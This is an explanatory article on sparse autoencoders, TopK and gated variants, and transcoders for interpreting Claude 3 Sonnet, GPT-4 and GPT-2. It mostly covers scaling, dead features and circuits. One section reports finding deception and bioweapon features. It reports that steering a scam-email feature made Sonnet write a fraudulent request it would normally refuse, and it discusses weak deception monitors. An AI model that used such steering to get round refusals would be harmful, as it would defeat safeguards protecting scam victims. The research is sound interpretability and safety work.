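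The remaining reason is what the team calls cross-layer superposition. Training doesn't force a language model to compute a feature in a single layer, so the computation may be spread over several, and an autoencoder on one MLP layer would then capture only a fragment. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all previous layers, so a feature computed across layers 10 to 14 should be complete by layer 15. Any parts that later layers add are still missing, which Templeton and colleagues regarded as a very fundamental problem.

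All three dictionaries averaged fewer than 300 active features per token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead features rose steeply with dictionary size.

| Features | Dead | Still alive (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In the largest run, about 22 million features were dead, meaning they never fired on the 10-million-token test sample. Going from 4 million to 34 million features made the dictionary about eight times larger but only about quadrupled the number of live features. A month earlier, the same team had reported dictionaries with single-digit millions of features, fewer than 1% of them dead. The 4-million-feature Sonnet run was in that size range, but 35% of its features were dead, so the April result didn't carry over to a production model. Templeton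 and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce the number of dead features.

Some of the dead features may just be rare. The team found that a dictionary becomes more likely than not to contain a feature for a concept when the concept's frequency in the training data is close to one divided by the number of live features, or about one in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. A feature that fired that often would be absent from a sample of 10 million tokens about 43% of the time ($e^{-10/12}$), and the team would count it as dead. Real features usually fire on more than a single word, so rarity probably explains only a minority of the dead features.

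The largest dictionary was well beyond the size that had looked daunting in 2023. Anthropic didn't publish the width of Sonnet's residual stream, but it is surely wider than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, and even at that width a dictionary of 34 million features would have about 52 billion parameters.

### What reappeared at scale

Features split in larger dictionaries, as they had in the one-layer model. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also covered topics that the smallest one lacked, such as earthquakes. The group of earthquake features lay close to features for related places and ideas, so features with similar directions again had similar meanings.

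Features also kept their advantage over neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, but showing this took a different test. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so an autoencoder trained on it might rediscover neurons from earlier MLP layers. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They then had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for features on average. An earlier version of Claude did the judging in 2023, so the scores from the two papers aren't comparable, but both comparisons favour features.

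Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Common chemical elements almost always had a feature, while rare ones mostly did not. If the relation between a concept's frequency and the dictionary size needed to capture it holds, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, roughly 80 times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary had. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own, because several broader features can together identify it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to pick out New York City.

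### What a one-layer model could not show

Most features in the one-layer model concern the current token and its surroundings. One large dictionary had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, each predicting a different set of nouns. Some of Sonnet's features depend on what a text means.

One feature responds to errors in computer code. It fires when a program in Python, C or Scheme misspells a variable called "right" as "rihgt", but not for the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. To test whether the model uses the feature, the team fixed the feature's value while the model ran, a technique known as steering. When they set it to three times its highest observed value on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code,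 the model predicted the output the corrected program would have given.

A second code feature tracks addition. It fires on the name of a function that adds two numbers, and on a function that only calls such a function. When the team switched it on in a prompt about multiplying 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

Features in Sonnet also respond to the same subject in different languages. In each of several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature over the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article. By contrast, the one-layer model's Arabic feature responds to Arabic script, whatever the text is about.

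More surprisingly, features responded to pictures, although the team had trained the autoencoders only on text. The bridge feature fires on photographs of the bridge, and a feature for backdoors in software fires on images of hidden cameras and jewellery with a concealed USB drive. The one-layer model could not have shown this because it processed only text. Templeton and colleagues saw the response to images as a hopeful sign for safety work, because an inspection tool has to keep working on inputs unlike its training data, but they cautioned that the evidence was very preliminary.

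In a deeper model, features can also represent intermediate steps in a computation. Given the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", Sonnet's likely answer is Sacramento. The team switched off each active feature in turn and measured how far the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany fell. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Picking the most active features would have missed most of these. The California feature, for example, ranked 97th by activation strength. A quick linear estimate of each feature's effect worked much better. Eight of its top ten features were also in the top ten by measured effect. The team called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method found only features for the input or output.

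### What the names of features leave out

Templeton and colleagues named the Golden Gate Bridge feature after its strongest activations, nearly all of which are references to the bridge. Its weaker activations include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert Huben, a co-author of the September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, argues that such names give a false sense of security. He writes that most of the time this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

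The paper's evidence is consistent with his point. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each of four hand-picked features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description clearly identifies the text). Strong activations scored very high and weak ones scored lower. The Arabic feature in the one-layer model had shown the same pattern, with Arabic making up 25% of the text at the bottom of its activation range.

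Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. The argument for this is good in the one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its activation. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues had conceded that the claim rests on conjecture and rules of thumb. The Sonnet paper adds some empirical support. Rounding small activations down to zero can make features more specific without increasing the reconstruction error much, so the weak activations probably carry little information.

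The objection matters little for steering, where researchers push a feature far above its normal range anyway. It is more serious for monitoring, because an alarm that goes off whenever a "deception" feature is above zero could be wrong most of the time, and the right threshold would have to be tested separately. The team also had trouble measuring how often a feature fails to activate on text that matches its name.

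### The limits the team stated

Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, flattery, security flaws in code and the production of biological weapons. Adjusting some of them changed the model's behaviour in worrying ways. When the team set a feature for scam emails to ten times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a request for a million dollars, which it would normally have refused to do. Even so, the paper stresses that the work does not show any of these features to be useful for safety. A model with information about lying will have a feature for it, whether or not the model lies. The autoencoders' training data also contained none of the chat-style text that Anthropic uses to fine-tune Claude, although most people use the model through chat.

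The team's deepest worry was that it had no principled way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. It used reconstruction error and sparsity as proxies for interpretability, but nobody knows how to trade one off against the other. The team could therefore use scaling laws to work out how to lower the loss, but not to tell whether a lower loss meant a better dictionary. Even a perfect dictionary would leave the attention heads unexplained, and the team suspected that these have a superposition problem of their own.

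The October 2023 forecast about computing needs still held, though in a different form. The team trained three dictionaries for one point in the model and believed they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features there. It estimated that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had, and concluded that the field needed significantly more efficient algorithms.

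The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of active features, a known weakness. Templeton and colleagues believed that this significantly harmed their autoencoders, regardless of dictionary size or compute. They tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which improved the numerical measures but gave less interpretable features. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 uses no L1 penalty.

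## OpenAI's route to GPT-4: a different way to keep features sparse

Gao and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the encoder's $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Researchers therefore choose the number of active features directly, and the training loss contains only the reconstruction error.

### How the L1 penalty shrinks activations

The encoder of a standard SAE both selects the active features and estimates how strong each one is. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the sparsity penalty is useful only for the selection. The penalty biases the strength estimates, which is the shrinkage seen in the triangle example of the first section.

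Suppose an activation vector contains four features with perpendicular directions and strengths 3, 1, 0.3 and 0.1, and a researcher wants only the two strongest to be active. As in the earlier example, the best activation for each feature is its true strength minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. Setting the third feature to zero therefore requires $\lambda$ to be at least 0.6. At 0.6, the first two fall to 2.7 and 0.7, and the squared error is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.28$. Keeping the two strongest features at full strength would give an error of $0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.10$, so the penalty nearly triples the error for the same number of active features. It also distorts the proportions, since the strongest feature loses 10% and the second loses 30%. A sparser dictionary needs a larger $\lambda$, which makes the shrinkage worse.

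Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey had drawn attention to this problem in February 2024, in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. They cited the September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, in which replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction raised the perplexity of a small model, Pythia-70m, from 25 to 40. This is roughly like having to guess among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. Shrinkage accounts for some of this increase, though not necessarily most.

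### Keeping the k largest activations

In the notation used for the 2023 autoencoder, the encoder and the loss become

$$f = \text{TopK}(W_e(x - b_d)), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

A training step works as follows:

1. The encoder subtracts the bias vector from $x$ and multiplies the result by $W_e$, which gives one number per feature.
2. TopK finds the $k$ largest of these numbers and sets all others to zero.
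3. The decoder rebuilds $x$ from the $k$ remaining features, exactly as before.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error, and only the $k$ selected features receive a gradient.

The rule comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which applied it to small images such as handwritten digits. The paper found that $k$ also affects what the features represent. With $k = 100$ the features were small, local fragments of digits, and with $k = 40$ they were longer strokes.

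Makhzani and Frey also proved a condition under which a one-step encoder picks the right features. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap (absolute dot product) between any two directions in the dictionary, and let $z_1$ and $z_k$ be the strengths of the strongest and weakest active features. The selection is correct if

$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1}$$

In the triangle example, $\mu = \frac{1}{2}$, so the guarantee covers only one active feature. For it to cover 32 equally strong active features, no two directions could overlap by more than $\frac{1}{64}$. Language-model features cluster in similar directions, so large dictionaries almost certainly violate this condition. The case for TopK on GPT-4 therefore rests on experiments.

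Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by fixing which features were active on each token and then searching for the activations that gave the lowest error. For ReLU autoencoders, the search raised the activations on average, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down. For TopK autoencoders, it raised some and lowered others, with no overall tendency. The search reduced the error of both kinds, probably because a one-step encoder doesn't correct for overlaps between features. The search closed only part of the gap in error between the two kinds, so TopK autoencoders must also have learned better feature directions or selected better features for each token.

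With 32,768 features, TopK had a lower error than ReLU at the same number of active features, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. Its features also had fewer stray activations. Gao and colleagues explained GPT-2 small's features with short token patterns. The share of activations these patterns covered was at least 1.5 times as large for TopK features as for ReLU features, with only slightly lower precision.

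TopK has drawbacks of its own. Every token gets exactly $k$ features, whether it is a comma or a word in a dense technical passage, and Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding differences between language models, uses a later variant that ranks the activations of a whole batch of $N$ tokens together and keeps the $N \times k$ largest, so a complex token can use more than $k$ features. TopK autoencoders also overfit to their value of $k$, so the reconstruction gets worse when many more features are kept per token than in training. Adding a second loss term for $4k$ features, with a weight of $\frac{1}{8}$, fixed this but slightly raised the error at $k$.

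### Two measures against dead features

Features can still die without the L1 penalty, because a feature that is never among the $k$ largest gets no gradient. Makhzani and Frey had already seen this with $k = 15$. They started training with $k = 100$, so that every feature had a chance of being selected, and lowered $k$ steadily over the first half of training.

Gao and colleagues kept $k$ fixed. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature starts out measuring the input along the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, which OpenAI describes as concurrent work, used the same initialisation.

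They also added an auxiliary loss, which they call AuxK. For each input, the autoencoder computes the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ that the live features leave behind. It then takes the 512 dead features with the largest activations and uses them to predict $e$. If $\hat{e}$ is their prediction, the full loss is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{32}\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

The dead features compete only with each other in this step, so some of them always receive a gradient, which pushes them toward whatever the live features are missing. The extra term adds only about 10% to the compute because the encoder has already calculated all the activations. AuxK, which OpenAI used in its largest run, closely resembles the ghost gradients that had disappointed Anthropic on larger models and that Anthropic had dropped by April 2024.

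In the 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4, 7% of the features were dead. That leaves about 15 million live features, more than the 12 million in Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which was twice the size. Without OpenAI's two measures against dead features, up to 90% of features died, but that figure comes from a 2-million-feature dictionary for GPT-2 small, so the two percentages are not a controlled comparison. OpenAI's ReLU baselines, which used resampling on GPT-2 small and Anthropic's gradual increase of the sparsity penalty on GPT-4, also had few dead features. The improvement therefore seems to come from measures against dead features and not from TopK itself.

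OpenAI still used this method a year later. The autoencoder for GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has the same 512 auxiliary features and weight of $\frac{1}{32}$, with $k = 64$ and 2.1 million features.

### From GPT-2 small to GPT-4

OpenAI worked with GPT-2 small, an open model with 768 dimensions in its residual stream. It also used a series of models of increasing size, ending with GPT-4, that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. The series let the team measure how the method changes with the size of the language model, which neither Anthropic paper had done systematically. The GPT-4 autoencoders took their input from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model, later than Anthropic's midpoint, using text passages of only 64 tokens.

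The team swept learning rates on small dictionaries and extrapolated the trend to large ones. The highest rate at which training converged fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features, so a dictionary four times as large needs half the rate. The 16-million-feature run used 40 billion tokens. The team had to split the autoencoder into 512 parts and write special code that skips the zeros. Without that code, the largest runs could have been ten times slower. Even so, the team ran out of compute before the 16-million-feature dictionary converged.

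Gao and colleagues measured scaling in two ways. The first was Anthropic's approach of finding the lowest loss for a given compute budget. They considered this arguably unprincipled for autoencoders, because their purpose is to find features, and a larger dictionary can reach a lower error by having more features to choose from. They therefore also trained dictionaries to convergence. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. Ten times as many features need about 4.5 times as many tokens and about 45 times the compute.

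At convergence, the normalised error on GPT-4 followed

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

Two of the fitted constants, $\gamma = -0.042$ and $\beta_n = -0.017$, determine how fast the error falls as $n$ grows. The first term also contains $\beta_k = 0.26$ and $\alpha = -0.50$, and the second term has $\eta = -0.085$ and $\zeta = -1.32$. For a fixed $k$, the part with $n$ in it is a power law with exponent $\beta_n + \gamma \ln k$. This is about −0.16 for $k = 32$ and −0.22 for $k = 128$, so a tenfold larger dictionary removes 31% of the reducible error in one case and 40% in the other.

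The remaining part is a floor, about 0.20 for $k = 32$ and 0.18 for $k = 128$, that adding features cannot lower. The team hadn't expected a floor, since a large enough dictionary can in principle reproduce any input. Its best explanation is that some of the activations have little structure and behave like noise. When the researchers trained autoencoders on random Gaussian data with 768 dimensions, the error fell with an exponent of only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations. The floor could mean that a sparse dictionary cannot describe about a fifth of GPT-4's activation variance, but the curve was fitted over a limited range of sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger dictionaries.

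The most important result for moving a method from small models to large ones is that, with $k$ fixed at 32, larger language models needed more features to reach the same error. The exponent was also worse, so each additional feature reduced the error by less. An error curve from a small model therefore underestimates the error on a large one and overestimates how much adding features will reduce it. Holding $k$ fixed may exaggerate the effect if larger models use more features per token.

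### What 98.2% recovered leaves out

The team tested the 16-million-feature dictionary by running GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real residual stream. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of its compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on the usual measure, the fraction of loss recovered.

Both figures describe the same run. The usual measure is

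$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with all activations set to zero. Setting the residual stream to zero wipes out everything the model has computed up to that point, including which token it is reading, so $L_{\text{zero}}$ is enormous and almost any reconstruction looks good. With made-up losses of 2 for the normal model and 12 for the zeroed one, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18. A rise of 0.18 sounds small, but a language model's loss falls so slowly with compute that it can take several times more compute to win it back.

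Zeroing the MLP layer was a milder baseline in the one-layer model of 2023 because it left the token and the attention output intact, so percentages from the two settings are not comparable.

On GPT-2 small, the score depends noticeably on the choice of baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) scores dictionaries against two baselines, a residual stream set to zero and one fixed at its average value. A dictionary with only 768 features, one per dimension of the stream, recovers 91.5% of the loss against the zero baseline and 87.6% against the average. With 12,288 features, the scores are 97.1% and 95.8%. For both dictionaries, the unrecovered share is about 45% larger against the average. Measuring the loss in equivalent compute avoids the problem, but it requires a series of comparable models of different sizes, which few researchers outside the large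 developers have for a commercial model.

The 10% figure covers only one point in the model and doesn't measure how readable the features are. The team reported that many randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, didn't fit a single meaning. It also warned that explanations can be too broad. For example, one feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" would score well on a test that mainly checks whether it covers the feature's activations. The team expected this problem to get worse as larger dictionaries produce more specific features.

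### The computing bill compared with the 2023 forecast

In 2023, the fear was that an autoencoder with 20 billion parameters could take more compute to train than its language model. OpenAI hasn't published the width of GPT-4's residual stream, but if it were 10,000, a dictionary with 16 million features would have 320 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues give no compute figure for that run, but their chart of the scaling runs shows compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining, with axis labels from one billionth to one hundred-thousandth. Even if the largest run took a hundred times more compute than the highest label, it would have used only 0.1% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so the fear was wrong by a wide margin for a dictionary of this size.

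A complete dictionary may still need far more compute, because fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024). At the convergence rate above, compute grows as $n^{1.65}$, so a dictionary 1,000 times larger would need about 90,000 times the compute. If the 16-million-feature run used one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, a 16-billion-feature dictionary for one layer would need about 90% as much compute as pretraining. This rough extrapolation is probably too low, because Gao and colleagues expect the number of tokens per feature to stop falling at some point.

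### Google DeepMind's gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the L1 penalty but applied it only to the part of the encoder that selects features. Their Gated SAE has two paths:

$$\pi = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

$$f = \mathbf{1}[\pi > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{mag}})$$

The gate $\pi$ determines whether each feature is on, the other path sets its strength, and $\odot$ multiplies the two results feature by feature. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive values of $\pi$. Because the on/off step has no slope, the gate would get no training signal from the reconstruction, so the team added a loss term that measures how well the gate's own values rebuild $x$ through a frozen copy of the decoder.

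The two paths share their directions, so the extra path adds very few parameters. The encoder is then equivalent to one that applies a single threshold to each feature, setting activations below it to zero and leaving those above it unchanged. For activations of 3, 1, 0.3 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 keeps only 3 and 1, as TopK does with $k = 2$.

The extra loss term makes each training step take 50% more compute, so the team compared its Gated SAEs with standard ones that had 50% more features. On Pythia-2.8B, Google's Gemma-7B and a one-layer model, Gated SAEs were better at every sparsity level, and at many points in these models they needed only half as many active features for the same loss. In a blind test, raters judged 342 features as interpretable, uninterpretable or in between. Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, but the difference wasn't statistically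 significant.

The most informative experiment tested whether shrinkage explains the Gated SAE's advantage. The team froze a standard SAE for the one-layer model and trained only a scale and a shift for each feature, which was enough to remove the shrinkage. This recovered only a small part of the advantage. Most of the harm from the L1 penalty came from the worse directions the autoencoder learned during training, which correcting the activations afterwards can't fix. OpenAI's search for better activations on a fixed set of active features supports the same conclusion.

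### Anthropic's replication in June 2024

In June 2024, Anthropic tested whether TopK and Gated SAEs were really better than its own standard version. It had already found with its tanh penalty that better numbers can come with less readable features. Both new designs had much lower error at the same number of active features and performed about equally well, although Anthropic had spent less effort tuning them and had left out AuxK.

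The designs differed in how many features fired often. The table shows how many were active on more than 1% and on more than 0.1% of tokens.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Active on over 1% | Active on over 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

At nearly the same L0, the Gated SAE had about 14 times as many features that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens as the standard one, but slightly fewer that fired on more than 1%. TopK had the largest number of very frequent features, even at $k = 20$. Frequent features are a concern because they contribute a lot to the reconstruction and are often hard to explain. In a run with $k = 100$, dozens of features fired on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable. Anthropic found no such problem in a run with $k = 20$ and 256,000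 features on an 18-layer model, and concluded that researchers should take advantage of the lower error by aiming for fewer active features.

Anthropic then scored 100 features by hand without knowing which autoencoder each came from, and found no discernible difference between the autoencoders in how consistent or complex their features were. The test left out weak activations, because their pattern would have revealed the autoencoder's design. In an automated test on 200 to 250 features per run, Claude-style explanations predicted the activations of a Gated SAE and of TopK with $k = 20$ as accurately as they predicted those of a standard SAE, which had a far higher error.

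After these tests, Anthropic was confident that the new designs carried little risk, but less sure that they found better features. An autoencoder that stops shrinking its activations has lower error even if its directions are no better. Anthropic wrote that the available evaluations "don't get to the heart of what we care about", which was whether the features help researchers debug a model, steer it or trace its circuits.

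## Transcoders on GPT-2-size models, 2024

Anthropic's June 2024 tests left open whether better autoencoders help researchers trace circuits. A circuit is the part of a model's computation that produces a particular behaviour, and tracing one means working out which features in early layers switch on which features in later layers. The same month, Dunefsky and colleagues published their full paper on transcoders. They saw a problem with using SAEs for this, which a lower reconstruction error would not fix.

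### Why SAE features are hard to trace through an MLP layer

Separate SAEs can identify the features active before and after an MLP layer. The earlier features affect the later ones through the layer's neurons (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small). A typical SAE feature combines very many neurons, so the effect of an earlier feature on a later one passes through thousands of nonlinear functions at once.

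Two neurons are enough to make the connection between two features depend on the input. Suppose an early feature has activation $z$, the neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(z-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(z-3)$, and a later feature adds the first neuron to twice the second. At $z = 2$ only the first neuron is on, so the later feature rises at the same rate as $z$. At $z = 4$ both are on, and the later feature rises three times as fast as $z$. Standard attribution methods multiply the early feature's activation by this slope, so their result describes one input only.

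Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that this feature activates a later feature. It doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature sometimes stays off when a Polish surname is present. Averaging over many sentences gives a more general measure, but doesn't show what happened in any particular sentence.

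### The transcoder equations

A transcoder replaces the MLP layer with a wider layer in which few units are active. If $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP layer, the transcoder computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d f + b_d$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The symbols mean the same as for the 2023 SAE, except that $\hat{y}$ is a prediction of the layer's output. The L1 penalty is the same, so it probably shrinks activations here too.

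As before, feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$ (row $i$ of $W_e$) and a decoder vector $d_i$. In an SAE both describe the same activations, but in a transcoder they can differ completely, because a feature may detect one thing and write another.

### Separating the input from the weights

The vector that enters a later MLP layer is the sum of everything earlier layers have added to the residual stream. If transcoders stand in for the earlier MLP layers, one term of that sum is $f_i d_i$, the contribution of feature $i$. A later feature $j$ takes the dot product of the whole sum with its encoder vector $e_j$, so the share that comes from feature $i$ is

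$$f_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The paper's central result is that the activation $f_i$ depends on the input, while the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights. A researcher can therefore compute the dot product without running the model on any text.

For a worked example, let the later feature have the encoder vector $e = (2, 1)$ and a bias of −3. A feature for Polish surnames writes $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a feature for English surnames writes $(0.8, -0.6)$. The dot products are $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$ and $1.6 - 0.6 = 1$. The two features then have these effects on two inputs:

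| | Polish feature | English feature | Sum | Later feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 6 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Input 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 6 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

The later feature is equally active on both inputs, but the Polish feature contributes the whole sum on the first and only a third of it on the second. The weights also show that English surnames can activate the later feature, though they need twice the activation that Polish surnames do. A Polish surname with an activation of 1 and no other support doesn't activate it, because the sum is 2 and the threshold is 3.

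The transformer rescales each vector before it enters a layer, and Dunefsky and colleagues treat that rescaling as a constant, which is an approximation. The dot product also doesn't measure how often the earlier feature fires, so a strong connection may matter on very few inputs.

The same calculation works for the model's vocabulary. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with a token's starting vector measures how much that token directly activates the feature. The scores for all tokens are called the feature's de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top entries were name fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which show that it detects mostly Polish surnames.

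### Attention heads and the search for a circuit

Features also affect later features on other tokens, through attention heads. A head decides how much weight $a$ to give an earlier token, and multiplies that token's vector by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ before adding it to the current one. The contribution of feature $i$ on the earlier token to feature $j$ on the current token is therefore

$$a \times f_i \times (d_i \cdot W_{OV}^T e_j)$$

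The last factor again depends only on weights. If it equals 3 and the earlier feature has an activation of 4, a head that gives the token an attention weight of 0.5 contributes 6, and a head that gives it 0.1 contributes 1.2. The method takes $a$ from the model's run and doesn't explain why the head attended to that token.

With these two formulas, a greedy search can build a circuit for one feature on one token:

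1. Compute the direct contributions of all earlier features and attention heads.
2. Keep the $k$ largest and drop the rest.
3. Find the top contributors to each one that remains, which extends every path one step further back.
4. Keep only the $k$ most important paths, and repeat until they reach the chosen length.
5. Merge the paths into one graph.

The pruning keeps the graph small enough to read, but the search can miss an influence spread across many weak contributors, since none of them may rank in the top $k$.

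### Guessing a feature's meaning without reading the text

The authors tested the method by trying to explain randomly chosen features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers without seeing any text that activated them. They could use token positions, activations and anything computed from the weights. This rule was meant to keep them from looking for a circuit that fit the examples, as people tend to do once they have read them.

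In one study they traced a feature on token 37 of a passage without seeing the text. Token 37 activated features whose de-embeddings were variants of the semicolon. Token 36 contributed through a feature for years such as 1971 and 1973, token 35 through a feature for surnames, and token 31 through a feature for an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside academic citations. The passage contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and other examples that strongly activated the feature were also semicolons in citations.

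First-layer features often respond to a single token, so knowing which ones are active almost reveals the text. In six of the nine studies, the researchers therefore did not let themselves use that information. Nine features from one layer are too few to estimate how often the method would work elsewhere.

### Comparison with SAEs on three models

Transcoders would be a poor replacement for SAEs if their features were harder to interpret. To check, the researchers took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both for the same layer of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. They shuffled the features and, without knowing which tool each came from, judged whether there was a pattern in the passages that activated it most.

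| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three features out of 50 could easily be due to chance, so the result supports only a claim of parity. The gap was larger among interpretable features that seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, with 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder.

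The numerical comparison covered one MLP layer in each of GPT-2 small (120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Several transcoders and several SAEs were trained on each layer with different L1 penalties. Each one's output then replaced the layer's real output, and the model's loss was measured on 3.2 million tokens. At the same number of active features, the transcoders' loss was equal to or lower than the SAEs', and the gap seemed to widen on the larger models.

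This is encouraging for scaling, but the test favoured transcoders in one respect. Because compute was limited, both tools were trained with the same learning rate, which was chosen by tuning transcoders. The test was also easy to score well on. On GPT-2 small, the charted losses run only from about 3.60 to 3.68, and they include a model whose MLP layer always outputs its average. Losing one layer raises the loss so little that a good score for a single replacement is weak evidence about replacing every layer at once.

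### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

The most detailed test used a behaviour that other researchers had already analysed. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and measured its predictions for the next two digits. Their score was the total probability of years after the start year minus that of all other years. A model that put 90% on later years would score 80%, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%.

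They found that attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLP layers raise the probability of later years. They then examined the neurons in one of these layers, MLP 10. No single neuron can compute "greater than", because a neuron's input only scales its fixed effect on the output, while the correct set of years changes with the start year. Together, the ten most important neurons computed it imperfectly.

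A transcoder feature also scales a fixed effect, so it has the same limit. Dunefsky and colleagues asked whether fewer features than neurons would be enough. They ran 100 prompts, one for each two-digit start year, and ranked the features of a transcoder for MLP 10 by how much their activations varied. The top features received their strongest input from two-digit numbers earlier in the sentence, through the same layer 9 attention head that the 2023 study had singled out. Each fired for start years in a certain range and raised the probability of later years. The connections computed from weights alone also led back to two-digit numbers. The researchers hadn't fully expected this, since only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

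"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" compared features with neurons by keeping only the top $k$ of each and setting the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, features scored higher than neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Adding the 24th feature sharply lowered the score. That feature raised all years about equally, and performance recovered without it. The problem could be traced to this feature because the task has a known right answer, which is rarely true of a behaviour someone is investigating for the first time.

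Even without the bad feature, the transcoder never matched the original model. The scores on the chart, including the one for the model with MLP 10 removed, range from about 0.65 to 0.85, so the layer accounts for at most about 0.2 of the score. The experiment gives a compact, approximate description of one layer's part in the task but doesn't describe the other three MLP layers.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a later paper from Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a cross-layer transcoder on the same task and got less tidy results. The team picked features from a single prompt with the start year 1711 and tested them on about 100 start years. One feature had an effect only for start years from 6 to 14, much like the range features of 2024. The highest-ranked feature mostly promoted years above 60, whatever the start year, so it could support 62 as an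 answer even when the start year was 90. Goodfire doesn't know why this feature seems so insensitive to the start year, but suggests that measuring it in isolation may hide how it works with others. Choosing features from one prompt may also have played a part.

### What remained for larger models

The paper traced circuits only in GPT-2 small, the smallest of its three models. It called for more systematic evidence than a few case studies and left three technical problems open.

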